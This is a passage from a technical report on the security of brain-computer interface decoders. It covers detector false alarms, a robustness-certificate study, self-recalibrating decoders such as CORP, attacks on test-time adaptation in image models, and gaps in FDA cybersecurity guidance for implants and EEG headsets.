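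### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A user cannot work out from a high AUC how often a detector will interrupt them, because that depends on the threshold the developer chooses for raising an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more genuine recordings. Chen and Wu did not report results at any particular threshold.

Suppose a detector checks one decision a second and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones:

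3,600 decisions × 0.01 = 36 false alarms per hour

If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of decisions, it would raise 360 false alarms over the 36,000 decisions made in ten hours. If an attacker altered ten decisions during that time and the detector caught nine, only 9 of the 369 alarms would be genuine. A user or caregiver would soon have good reason to ignore them. To limit false alarms to one in ten hours, the detector could wrongly flag only one decision in 36,000.

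Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a detector with a high AUC may miss many altered trials. If the scores for clean and altered trials followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 96 percent would catch about 56 percent of altered trials at that rate, and one with an AUC of 82 percent would catch only about 15 percent. These figures are rough because real scores may not follow such curves.

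Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the 36 false alarms to about one every three hours if errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a clenched jaw or a loose electrode can disturb several seconds of EEG. The rule would also miss an attacker who alters only one decision at a time.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. In the P300 speller that Zhang and colleagues attacked, one letter took 180 flashes, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per flash would produce an average of 1.8 false alarms per letter. If the speller ignored only the flagged flashes, the user would hardly notice, because the others would still count. If any alarm canceled the whole letter, only about 16 percent of letters would get through (0.99¹⁸⁰), and the user would lose 31.5 seconds for each canceled letter. If an alarm locked the speller, someone with no other way to communicate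 could not call for help.

A wheelchair that stops for a second is a nuisance in a hallway but could be dangerous in the middle of a road. A seizure detector that discards a suspicious recording might miss the start of a seizure. The woman whose defibrillator switched to an unsuitable backup mode was similarly harmed by the device's response to a suspected attack. An attacker could also make a decoder unusable by setting off alarms, without controlling its output.

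These detectors stay fixed after training, unlike defenses that update during use, so a developer can at least measure their false-alarm rate before release. That measurement would need long recordings of ordinary use, including movement and poor electrode contact, not just equal numbers of clean and altered trials.

### What the certificate study certified

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that covers every perturbation within a budget, whereas a test can only show that particular attacks failed. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, July 2026) reported that EEGNet lost 25.7 percentage points of accuracy at a budget of 0.25 while a certificate remained valid for all nine people tested. These results don't contradict each other, because the certificate guaranteed something much weaker than correct answers.

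The study used PGD attacks and a public dataset of four imagined movements, with one session from each person for training and another for testing. The table shows accuracy for EEGNet and two older designs, which combine the electrode signals to bring out differences between movements and then apply a linear classifier. The second older design does this separately for several frequency bands.

| Decoder | No attack | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 1.0 |
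|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 59.4% | 53.7% | 33.7% | 3.0% |
| Older design | 58.6% | 52.1% | 25.1% | 0.3% |
| Older design, several bands | 61.7% | 56.4% | 37.3% | 2.7% |

The certificate relies on a number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly a decoder can amplify a change to its input. If the perturbation is no larger than ε, the decoder's scores move by at most Lε:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ Lε

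Here f(x) is the list of scores for the possible answers. The certificate passed whenever the measured movement stayed within this limit. If L is calculated correctly, the movement can never exceed the limit, for any decoder or any attack, so passing was no evidence of whether the decoder was safe.

Whether the answer changes depends on the decision margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Suppose a decoder gives "left hand" a score of 2.0 and "right hand" 1.4, with the other two answers far behind. The margin is 0.6. An attacker can close it by lowering the first score by 0.3 and raising the second by 0.3. The total movement is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, which is the margin divided by √2. The decoder's choice is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if

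margin > √2 × Lε

With Lε = 0.2, the right side is 0.28 and the answer is safe. With Lε = 20, the certificate allows the scores to move almost 50 times as far as needed to change the answer.

Lε is often large because of how L is usually calculated. The usual method, which Bindra also used, finds a limit on how much each layer of the network can amplify a change, then multiplies these limits together. If the limit is three for each of four layers, L is 3⁴ = 81, and a budget of 0.25 gives an Lε of about 20. The product is a valid limit, but it is often too loose to be useful. The true effect is usually much smaller, because the change that one layer amplifies most is rarely the one that the next layer amplifies most.

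Bindra also applied the margin test, which does protect the decoder's chosen class, and this gave the more informative result. The test certified no trials at any budget above zero, so the fall in accuracy did not contradict it. The study found a certificate that guaranteed the wrong property, but it did not show that a valid certificate of the chosen class had failed.

Bindra recognizes much of this, calling the result "a gap, not a contradiction" and acknowledging that the limit is loose. However, the abstract says the gap between certificate and accuracy "persists" across all three decoders. The study does not support this for the two older designs, because it did not certify them and showed only that they are also vulnerable to the attack.

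An attack gives an upper bound on a decoder's worst-case accuracy, and a valid certificate gives a lower bound. At a budget of 0.05, PGD reduced EEGNet's accuracy to 53.7 percent and the margin test certified no trials, so its worst-case accuracy lies between 0 and 53.7 percent. A stronger attack or a tighter certificate would narrow this range. The lack of certified trials does not mean that every trial was vulnerable. Bindra suggests calculating L only for inputs near real recordings, but has not yet tested whether this would certify any trials.

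A certificate for a decoder is therefore informative only if it gives the perturbation budget and the share of trials whose predictions it protects within that budget. Even then, ordinary faults can exceed the budget, and the certificate would not cover them. In the same study, adding noise in one frequency band lowered EEGNet's accuracy by up to 32 points, and removing a quarter of the channels lowered it by 24.

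## Decoders and detectors that keep learning after deployment

Most defenses tested on EEG decoders stay fixed after training, but brain signals keep changing, so many decoders continue to update during use. Updating can keep them accurate for months, but it can also let a false or faulty signal change how the decoder interprets later ones.

In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues list several causes of drift in implants: the electrodes move, the hardware ages, neurons change, and users vary how they attempt a movement. A neuron's baseline firing rate can shift within minutes, while the movements it responds to often change over days. An earlier handwriting decoder misread 1.5 percent of characters when tested on a new day less than a week after its last training data was collected, but was much less accurate when the gap exceeded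 two weeks.

Developers can train a decoder to tolerate more drift, as Sussillo and colleagues did with two monkeys. Fan and colleagues argue that this only postpones recalibration. In ordinary recalibration, the user stops communicating and copies known sentences so that the decoder has correct answers to learn from. Self-recalibration avoids this interruption, but the system has to generate the answers it learns from.

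### How CORP recalibrates itself

Fan and colleagues' method, Continual Online Recalibration with Pseudo-labels (CORP), updates a handwriting decoder after every sentence:

1. The user attempts to write a sentence by hand. A neural network turns spike counts from 192 electrodes into probabilities for letters and punctuation marks.
2. A small language model with a vocabulary of 130,000 words turns these probabilities into likely sentences. A larger one, GPT2-XL, picks the best candidate.
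3. CORP uses this corrected sentence as a pseudo-label, meaning that it treats the system's own output as the true answer.
4. CORP mixes the new recording with older ones from a store called a replay buffer, adds some artificial noise, and trains the network on the mixture.

CORP stops training when the loss falls below a set threshold. Developers usually decide when to stop by testing a model on separate data with known answers, but CORP has none for the current day. When Fan and colleagues lowered the threshold, the decoder's error rate first fell and then rose, as the network also began to learn the mistakes in the pseudo-labels.

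### One participant over 403 days

Participant T5 was a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. He used the system in 15 sessions over 403 days and wrote about 58 sentences per session. Each session compared the original decoder, which stayed frozen, with a version that CORP kept updating. The average word error rate was 26.5 percent for the frozen decoder and 6.2 percent for the updated one. The published accuracy of 93.84 percent is 100 percent minus the updated decoder's error rate.

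An update took about nine seconds, while T5 needed 36 seconds to write a sentence. In a later analysis of the recordings, about ten sentences were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. The same analysis compared CORP with a method designed to make new signals resemble old ones without using any text. That method had worked for moving a cursor, but on handwriting it left the word error rate at 23 percent, the same as no recalibration. CORP lowered the rate to 3.7 percent, and training on the true sentences lowered it to 2.1 percent.

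Fan and colleagues also removed parts of CORP one at a time and measured errors in the network's output before the language models corrected it:

| Version of CORP | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 4.8% |
| Without added noise | 5.9% |
| Without the replay buffer | 6.4% |
| Updating only the input layer | 7.0% |
| Without language-model corrections | 19.2% |

The system relied mostly on the language models, so the results depend on how predictable the text is. T5 copied sentences from a standard collection of English, but people also write names, private abbreviations and words from other languages. If a name is missing from the vocabulary, the system replaces it with another word and then trains the decoder on the replacement. The study did not measure how often this would happen in ordinary conversation.

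The comparison with the frozen decoder is strong evidence that self-recalibration worked for T5, but it involved one person, and the researchers stopped the decoder by hand when he said he had finished a sentence.

### Gains for EEG and spiking networks

An EEG decoder for motor imagery doesn't output sentences that can be corrected, so other methods use the signals themselves or the decoder's confidence. Duan, Hao and colleagues (2025) updated the decoder after every trial in *Online Adaptation via Dual-Stage Alignment and Self-Supervision*. They first adjusted the new recording to match the overall statistics of the training data, then trained the decoder on its own predicted probabilities. In *Tailoring deep learning for real-time brain-computer interfaces*, Wimpff, Zerfowski and Yang (2025) adjusted the statistics but left the rest of the decoder unchanged.

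*Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks for Intracortical Neural Decoding* (Tang, 2026) adapts a spiking neural network, which could run on an implant's small power supply. The method freezes the trained decoder and adds adjustable weights that make up less than 9 percent of the total. It tunes these weights until the network's internal activity resembles that of the first day.

| Study | Task | Tested on | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
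|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | SSVEP | 45 people | 71.8% correct | 76.7% correct |
| Duan and colleagues | Motor imagery | 119 people | 72.5% correct | 76.2% correct |
| Wimpff and colleagues | Motor imagery | 79 people | 68.3% correct | 71.2% correct |
| Wimpff and colleagues | Motor imagery | 54 people | 72.4% correct | 76.9% correct |
| Tang | Arm movement, intracortical | One monkey | R² of 0.09 | R² of 0.33 |

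An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The monkey's decoder scored 0.59 on its first day, so adaptation recovered about half of the lost performance. All three studies used stored recordings, and the figures for Wimpff and colleagues are the best of five variants.

The gains for EEG are modest, but recent data can be more useful than an older calibration session. In the group of 54 people, Wimpff and colleagues also adapted the decoder to recordings from each person's earlier session. Accuracy fell slightly below that of the unadapted decoder, even when the recordings were correctly labeled.

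### Learning from mistakes

A decoder that trains on its own output can reinforce its errors. Duan and colleagues compared their method with one called T3A, which replaces part of the decoder with averages of the trials it has classified confidently. If the decoder confidently mistakes an imagined left-hand movement for a right-hand one, that trial shifts the right-hand average toward left-hand trials. Even with untampered recordings, T3A reduced EEGNet's accuracy on the largest motor imagery dataset from 84 to 50 percent, about the same as guessing between two hands.

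Speech decoders can fail in a similar way after a long gap. *ALIGN* tested a lightweight method similar to CORP on recordings from two people with ALS, updating the decoder after every sentence. For one participant, an ordinary decoder had a word error rate of 56 percent in the first test session and more than 90 percent from the second session on. With the same self-training, a decoder trained to ignore differences between sessions stayed between 29 and 33 percent. Pseudo-labels work only if the decoder is accurate enough for the language model to correct its output.

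For the other person, the ordinary decoder's word error rate was 51 percent 71 days after the last labeled training data, 87 percent after 84 days and 99 percent after 86 days. The paper gives no results for the same decoder without self-training on those days, so some of this rise may have come from drift alone. It claims only that self-training "may fail to correct, or even amplify" errors.

Fan and colleagues tested how well CORP tolerated bad labels by randomly changing letters in the true sentences. The decoder's error rate rose almost in proportion to the errors in the labels, though more slowly once a language model had corrected the output. Random mistakes are a relatively easy test because they partly cancel out over many sentences. A decoder that reads every "n" as an "m" would instead be trained on the same error each time.

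Training an updating decoder on a few new sentences can also overwrite what it learned from thousands of old ones, including how to recognize letters that the new sentences don't contain. CORP's replay buffer and Tang's frozen weights both address this, but neither guarantees that the old knowledge still fits the current signals.

Tang warns that adaptation can "fail silently", producing confident but wrong movements. Adaptation improved nine of the monkey's ten later sessions but not the one on day 8, when R² stayed just below zero. A more complex adaptation method also failed that day.

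### When a faulty electrode becomes normal

A program that monitors an electrode often compares each reading with a running baseline, an average that slowly follows the signal. Suppose the baseline b moves 5 percent of the way toward each new reading x:

new b = b + 0.05 × (x − b)

If a loose connection suddenly adds a constant 50 microvolts, the gap between the reading and the baseline shrinks by 5 percent each time. After n readings it is

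50 × 0.95ⁿ microvolts

After 20 readings, the gap is about 18 microvolts, so the baseline has absorbed 64 percent of the fault. An alarm set to sound above 30 microvolts would stop after ten readings, although the connection is still as loose. By the sixtieth reading, the gap is 2 microvolts. If a technician then repairs the connection, the correct readings will look almost 48 microvolts too low, and the alarm will sound for a healthy electrode.

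A slowly worsening fault may never set off the alarm. If the error grows by 1 microvolt per reading, the gap between the reading and the adapting baseline levels off at 1/0.05 = 20 microvolts, however large the total error becomes. A frozen baseline would reveal both faults, but in time it would also trigger alarms for ordinary drift.

A decoder often benefits from absorbing a constant offset, since the remaining signal may still show what the user intends. The danger is that removing the fault's effect also removes the evidence of the fault.

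The speed of this process depends on the size of each update and how often updates happen. Wimpff and colleagues gave each new window of EEG a weight of only 0.1 percent in their decoder's averages, but the windows overlapped and a new one began 16 times a second. After 1,000 windows, or about 16 trials, such an average has absorbed 63 percent of a constant offset. Duan and colleagues gave each new trial a weight of 70 percent, which would absorb 91 percent of the offset in two trials.

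### Attacks on image models that adapt

Security researchers have studied this kind of learning mainly in image recognition, where it is called test-time adaptation. An attacker only needs to submit inputs while the model is in use. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues needed access to the original training data, because they contaminated EEG recordings before training.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presented the first attack. This group is different from the one that reviewed attacks on EEG decoders. Many adapting models process images in batches and use batch normalization, so one person's image can change how the model classifies someone else's. When 5 percent of a batch was malicious, the model gave another user's unaltered image the attacker's chosen label more than 92 percent of the time. The images came from ImageNet-C, a standard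 test set of distorted photographs.

This attacker knew all the parameters the model had just before adapting and could see the other users' images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. In the main tests, the malicious images did not have to look natural, though the attack also worked when they did.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knew the original model but not its current parameters, could not see anyone else's images, and had to act while the model was adapting. The table shows how often seven adaptation methods misclassified other users' images from a ten-category dataset. The last column gives the worst result from seven types of attack.

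| Adaptation method | Errors, no attack | Errors, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 20% | 74% |
| RPL | 21% | 72% |
| EATA | 18% | 45% |
| TTAC | 17% | 34% |
| SAR | 19% | 27% |
| CoTTA | 16% | 18% |
| ROID | 16% | 19% |

TENT and RPL are simple methods that train on their own predictions without checking which inputs are suitable. CoTTA and ROID use slowly changing averages, and the attacks hardly affected them. They were less resistant on ImageNet-C, where one attack raised CoTTA's error rate from 63 to 72 percent.

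The frozen model, which did not adapt, misclassified 44 percent of the ten-category images because they were distorted in ways it had not seen in training. Four of the seven methods therefore made fewer errors under their worst attack than the frozen model made with no attack. But adaptation did not always help. On a similar set with 100 categories, TENT misclassified 60 percent of images without an attack, compared with 46 percent for the frozen model.

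### Countermeasures for image models

Wu and colleagues found that adversarial training worked well when combined with mixing statistics from the original training data into the model's normalization, which made it depend less on the current batch. Adapting to each image separately would also stop one user from affecting another, but such methods usually perform worse.

Su and colleagues added defenses to a simple adaptation method and measured errors under two attacks. One used inputs that made the model confident in a wrong answer, and the other used inputs that made it uncertain.

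| Defenses | Errors, confident inputs | Errors, uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 74% |
| Learning only from confident predictions | 46% | 36% |
| The same, plus altered copies of each image | 24% | 20% |
| The same, plus slow averaging of the model | 20% | 20% |
| Random resets alone | 30% | 51% |

A confidence threshold helped much less against inputs designed to produce confident mistakes. Randomly resetting 1 percent of the model's weights to their original values at each step helped on its own but added nothing to the other three defenses. The researchers used the same two attack goals throughout, so an attacker who targeted the combined defense might do better.

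### One user instead of many

These results may not apply to neural decoders. An online image service can receive inputs from strangers, while a speller or implant normally learns from one person. An attacker would have to get false signals into that person's recordings, and could then cause errors even if the decoder had stopped learning. CORP also learns from likely English sentences, unlike the image methods, and its user can see what it types.

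One reason to worry more about a decoder that learns is that it may retain what it learned from false signals after they stop, while a fixed decoder's errors end when the signals do. The single-user argument is also weaker if a manufacturer combines updates from many patients, or if a decoder normalizes trials in groups, as SAFE did in the EEG tests.

No one seems to have published an attack on a neural decoder that updates during use, either for EEG or for implants. This conclusion is tentative because the field is small, and Bagley and colleagues say that "concerningly little research" has addressed the security of neurotechnology. Failures of neural decoders without an attacker are therefore better documented than deliberate misuse of their learning.

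### Detectors that update themselves

The false-alarm rates of the fixed EEG detectors that Chen and Wu tested will change as the signals drift. Updating the detectors could correct for this drift, but a detector that learns has the same weakness as the running baseline. If it misses an altered recording and adds it to its examples of normal EEG, the next similar recording will look less suspicious to it.

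Learning only from recordings that pass the check causes a different problem, because the false-alarm rate can rise even when the signals have not changed. Suppose a detector flags any value more than two standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread) from the average. If genuine values follow a bell curve, it wrongly flags 4.6 percent of them. It then recalculates the standard deviation from the values it accepted. The result is smaller because the extremes are missing, so the limits tighten. The false-alarm rate rises to about 8 percent after one such update and 10 percent after two.

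The Abbott defibrillator that gave a woman unnecessary shocks had mistaken repeated connections from her home unit for a possible attack. A detector that learned from experience might have come to accept those connections as normal, but it might also have come to accept repeated connections from an attacker. Repetition alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the detector needs outside evidence, such as a record of which software the home unit is running.

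Pausing updates during an alarm would keep a detector from learning to treat a sudden fault as normal. But after a harmless permanent change, such as a new headset, the alarm would continue until someone reset it. The detector would also still adapt to a slow fault that never triggered the alarm.

### Limits, rollback and confirmation

Leaving a decoder fixed also harms users. For T5, roughly one word in four would have been wrong without adaptation, instead of one in sixteen. The case for adapting is weaker for the EEG decoders, which gained 3 to 5 percentage points and could lose far more with an unsuitable method.

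A frozen reference can help a system decide when to adapt. Tang compared each session with the first day, checking whether signals from the same electrodes still rose and fell together and whether the main patterns of activity had changed. Adaptation failed only in sessions that scored badly on both measures. This is promising, but only two of the 22 sessions failed, and Tang set the cutoffs after seeing which ones they were. The check needs testing on new recordings and other animals.

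A short test with known sentences would give more direct evidence about a text decoder, because the correct answers do not depend on the decoder's own output. At T5's speed, five sentences would take three minutes. That is a significant delay for someone who wants to talk, but much shorter than a full calibration every day.

Limiting the size of each update helps but is not enough, because many small steps in one direction can add up to a large change. A limit on the total distance from a trusted version would prevent that, but it would also eventually block legitimate adaptation, and someone would then have to approve a new trusted version. Letting only some parts change can also reduce accuracy. CORP, for example, made more errors when it updated only its input layer.

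Rollback means returning to a saved version after something goes wrong. It works only if someone notices the problem and can tell which versions came before it, so the system needs dated copies and independent tests. The system must also remove the suspect recordings from the replay buffer, or the restored decoder will learn from them again. An old version may be safe but inaccurate, as T5's frozen decoder was.

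For text, the user can supply the missing evidence. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes a speech decoder that learns from sentences its user has confirmed with an eye tracker. If the confirmation is reliable, this prevents a fluent but wrong sentence from becoming a training label. The review notes that updates still take time and assistance, and some people cannot control their eyes well enough to confirm sentences. The user also checks only the words, not the signal. If a faulty electrode did not affect the sentence, the user would correctly approve it, and the decoder could still learn to treat the fault as normal.

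For a communication implant, the evidence favors updating the decoder from sentences the user has confirmed, with a frozen reference to monitor the electrodes and saved versions to restore if an update fails. US rules on planned model changes affect which of these updates a manufacturer can allow. A wheelchair decoder is harder to protect because its user has no sentence to approve, and a wrong turn may cause harm before anyone can reject it. Until better checks exist, it would be safer to let it learn during supervised practice and keep it fixed while the chair is in use.

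## What FDA cybersecurity guidance and its record show

The FDA decides whether a manufacturer may sell an implanted decoder in the United States, and since March 2023 the law has made cybersecurity part of that decision. The law covers how manufacturers find and repair flaws in connected devices. It does not require them to test whether altered brain signals can fool a decoder, and the FDA's current cybersecurity guidance does not specifically recommend such a test.

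### From advice to law

The FDA began with guidance in October 2014 that advised manufacturers on what security information to include when applying to sell a device. A second guidance, in December 2016, covered security flaws found once patients are using the device. It distinguishes controlled risk, where the remaining risk of harm to patients is acceptably low, from uncontrolled risk, where it is not.

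Congress made some of this compulsory on December 29, 2022, when it added section 524B to the main US law on medical devices. The duties took effect 90 days later. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the FDA planned to wait until October 1, 2023 before it began immediately refusing applications for missing security details. Most applications for a device similar to one already on sale now use an electronic form. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the agency puts an application on hold if the form's cybersecurity section is inaccurate or lacks the relevant attachments.

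| Date | Step | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Premarket guidance | Advice on security information in applications |
| December 2016 | Postmarket guidance | Advice on flaws in devices already in use |
| December 2022 | Section 524B | Legal duties for makers of "cyber devices" |
| September 2023 | New premarket guidance | Replaced the 2014 advice and covered a device's whole life |
| June 2025 | Revised premarket guidance | Explained how the FDA interprets section 524B |
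| February 2026 | Revised premarket guidance | Matched the text to a new rule on quality management |

When the FDA replaced its nine-year-old advice with *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023), it explained that threats had become more frequent and more severe. It had published a draft in April 2022, before Congress passed the law. *From Vulnerability to Violation*, an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the agency now explicitly treated security as part of the quality rules that govern how companies design devices.

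The notice for the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025) describes a new section on who must comply with section 524B, which devices it covers and what documents it requires. The 2026 revision changed much less. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the agency used a procedure meant for minor changes and technical clarifications. The FDA issued the revision on February 3, the day after the new quality rule took effect.

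### What the law requires and what the FDA recommends

Only the middle column of this table is law. It comes from the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, which contains the text of section 524B. The last column comes from the FDA's guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), and a manufacturer may take another approach if that approach meets the law.

| Subject | Legal duty | Recommendation |
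|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | A plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after sale, including how to disclose them | Name the staff responsible, the sources they will watch and a schedule for security tests |
| Secure design | Processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure | Threat models, risk assessments, system diagrams, security testing and a secure development framework |
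| Repairs | Regular patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and patches as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risk | Measure how long patches take to develop and to reach devices in use |
| Software contents | A software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components | Give the list in machine-readable form, with the date when support for each component ends |

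A secure development framework is a set of practices meant to reduce the number and severity of flaws in a device, from its first design until it goes out of use. Neither the law nor the guidance prescribes a particular framework.

The recommendations still matter because the FDA can use them to judge whether a company has met its broad duty to provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. In one FDA example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. The agency might ask for more test data and, if the response were inadequate, would probably find that the product was not equivalent to the older one it resembles, so the manufacturer could not sell it on the basis of equivalence.

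Section 524B requires manufacturers to make patches available, but it does not require anyone to install them. Most implants can therefore stay unpatched, as most of Abbott's did.

The duties do not apply to applications that the FDA received before March 29, 2023, but they do apply when a later change to an older device needs a new application. Morgan Lewis warns that devices too outdated to patch cannot meet the requirements. The U.S. Code lets the government exempt categories of device by publishing a list, so the firm slightly overstates the point when it says that the statute contains no exceptions. An exemption would solve the company's legal problem, but patients would still have a device that nobody can patch.

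### An implanted decoder with a wireless link

Section 524B applies to a "cyber device", which must include software that the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorized. The device must also be able to connect to the internet and have technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

An implanted decoder that sends data by Bluetooth to a phone meets the first and third conditions. It also meets the second as the FDA reads it, because the agency counts any device that can reach the internet "whether intentionally or unintentionally". The FDA lists Bluetooth and other radio links, USB ports, and magnetic coils among the qualifying features. Some implants use these coils to exchange data with a programming device held close to the body. The law would therefore still cover the implant if the phone's internet connection were turned off.

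Even a research system with a wired connector could qualify if it plugs into a computer. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device “select updates” guidance* gives the practical rule that the FDA will probably regard any device that can receive a software update as a cyber device. The FDA's reading is sensible for security, since many attacks pass through a nearby phone or computer. But it stretches the ordinary meaning of "connect to the internet", and because the reading appears in guidance, a court could interpret the words more narrowly.

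The duties apply to a device that meets the definition only when someone files one of five kinds of application to market it. An application for an investigational device exemption, which allows an unapproved device to be tested on people, is not one of the five. Section 524B's main protection therefore does not cover the people who now use intracortical decoders in clinical trials.

The FDA recommends a smaller set of documents for trials:

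- a consent form that mentions cybersecurity risks
- diagrams of the whole system, of how updates reach it and of how one attack could harm several patients
- diagrams of functions with safety risks, such as programming the implant
- a software bill of materials
- general information about connections, their risks and updates

The FDA guidance says that threat models, risk assessments and security test results "could be helpful" but does not specifically recommend them at the study stage, because the agency wants to balance security against innovation and a design will probably change before the device is sold. That reasoning makes sense for a short study but is less convincing for a participant who relies on the system for years, as some already have. That participant faces the same risks as a future customer, with less evidence that anyone has tested the device against them.

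### A headset sold for wellness

Section 524B covers only medical devices, and whether a product is one depends largely on what the company says it is for. A consumer EEG headset technically resembles a cyber device because it contains software and usually has Bluetooth. But if the company sells it only for meditation or games and has no marketing application to file with the FDA, section 524B imposes no requirements on the company.

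The same hardware, with the same radio link and EEG, could fall under the law if the company sold it to detect seizures, because it would then have a medical purpose. A manufacturer that had to apply for permission to sell it would need the vulnerability plan, the secure processes and the list of software components.

This leaves a gap in an area where researchers have already found hundreds of flaws. Other laws fill part of it. DLA Piper points to the Federal Trade Commission's rule on health data breaches, which covers some apps and connected products outside the main US health privacy law, and to state laws on privacy and consumer health data. These laws may help someone whose recordings leak, but they are less suited to dealing with a false signal that makes a meditation program report the wrong state, because that attack doesn't require any data to leave the headset.

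### One reference to AI in 60 pages

The 60-page February 2026 guidance mentions artificial intelligence once, to state that general security objectives such as authenticity and availability also apply to devices containing AI. The term "machine learning" does not appear. Its recommended tests come from ordinary software security, and most of them would miss the weaknesses that researchers have found in EEG decoders.

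| Recommended test | What it looks for | Why it could miss a weak decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed and unexpected inputs | Software that fails when it receives invalid data | An EEG recording with a small perturbation is still valid data |
| Code analysis | Unsafe code and built-in passwords | The weakness is in what the decoder learned, and the code may be correct |
| Scans for known vulnerabilities | Components with published flaws | No public list describes the errors of a company's private decoder |
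| Penetration testing | Any flaw the testers can find and exploit | The testers may not include the decoder |

Penetration testing is the most promising of these, because skilled testers can attack anything the manufacturer puts in scope. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers test each protection against the threats in their own threat model. A manufacturer should therefore test for adversarial perturbations if it lists them as a threat, but one that leaves them out can follow the rest of the advice without testing for them.

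Some of the FDA's advice would stop attacks described earlier. The agency tells manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. It recommends cryptographic checks on commands and data, with protection against replay. It specifically mentions the link between a neurostimulator and its programmer, the kind of link that Marin and colleagues found unprotected. With these checks, an attacker could not alter a speller's EEG on its way to the computer without being detected.

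Cryptographic checks would not help against a false signal that enters through the electrodes. The FDA warns more generally that such checks "do not verify data validity", and suggests also checking that values fall within safe limits. That might catch a crude radio signal that overwhelms the EEG, but the small perturbations used against spellers would normally stay within any limits wide enough for real EEG.

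The guidance defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit, and a decoder's sensitivity to small perturbations fits that definition. Section 524B requires manufacturers to patch vulnerabilities that are known and unacceptable. But adversarial training usually reduces this sensitivity without removing it, and the FDA has not set an acceptable level of accuracy under attack, so a company could reasonably wonder whether adversarial training counts as a patch.

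### The 2021 guidance on implanted interfaces

In May 2021, the FDA issued guidance specifically for implanted brain-computer interfaces that help people with paralysis or amputation. The FDA calls it a "leapfrog" guidance, meaning early advice about a developing technology, and still lists it in its *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices*. The guidance does not cover interfaces outside the body, such as EEG headsets.

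In its 2021 document, the FDA wrote one short paragraph on cybersecurity, asking manufacturers to provide information "as appropriate" and directing them to its 2014 guidance. The agency replaced that guidance in 2023. It has since added a notice to the front of the 2021 document about newer advice on software in general, but the cybersecurity paragraph still cites the 2014 guidance. A developer who follows that reference without checking further would prepare for expectations from 12 years ago.

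The document is much more detailed about physical risks. It recommends tests of corrosion, leaking current, battery failure and the strength of the wires. Several of its recommendations come close to the attacks on decoders without covering them:

- **Electromagnetic compatibility.** Manufacturers should show that the implant works amid electromagnetic disturbance. These tests use standard disturbances, whereas an attacker can choose a signal that resembles brain activity.
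- **Wireless coexistence.** They should consider whether nearby Wi-Fi or other radio equipment could delay or block the implant's data. A blocked message is an ordinary fault as well as a possible attack.
- **System-level testing.** They should test all parts together, since one company may make the electrodes, another the decoder and a third the robotic arm.
- **Algorithm updates.** If software controls a wheelchair or prosthetic limb, they should include the hazards of changing the algorithm in their risk analysis.

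The FDA does not ask the manufacturer in any of these sections to search for inputs that would make the decoder choose the wrong movement. The item on algorithm updates is the most useful for a decoder that recalibrates itself, because it treats updates as a source of risk. However, the manufacturer decides which risks to examine.

### The draft on AI-enabled devices

In January 2025 the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft marked "Not for Implementation" that deals with machine learning much more directly. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the threats in the draft include data poisoning and attacks that steal a model or infer information from it. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, also lists evasion among the AI threats that manufacturers should now address.

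The draft lists poisoning and evasion as threats, which cover the backdoors and the speller perturbations, so it is harder for a manufacturer to claim that such attacks are outside its responsibility. But listing a threat does not specify a test, which would need a defined attacker, a perturbation size and a result to report. The FDA had still not finalized the draft when Blue Goat Cyber reviewed its status on October 22, 2026, almost two years after publication, so it had no force. Even a final version would be guidance and could not by itself create a legal duty to test a decoder.

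The agency's reviewers may be changing their expectations faster than it updates its documents. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about machine-learning devices, including some about poisoned data. The firm connects the increase to the draft and to CR515:2025, an industry report on the security of machine-learning devices that the FDA has formally recognized. Some companies received detailed questions about products whose only connection is a USB port.

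This is useful evidence that practice has changed, though it comes from one law firm's experience with its own clients and includes no figures. It also suggests a drawback of leaving guidance in draft. Companies may learn what the FDA expects only when a reviewer asks, and the public cannot see those questions or the answers.

### Planned changes and decoders that update themselves

A manufacturer that substantially changes a device may have to apply to the FDA again. For changes it can foresee, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes and how it will make and test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application.

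King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations* (2025) notes that the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, and that the 2025 draft encourages manufacturers to consider these optional plans.

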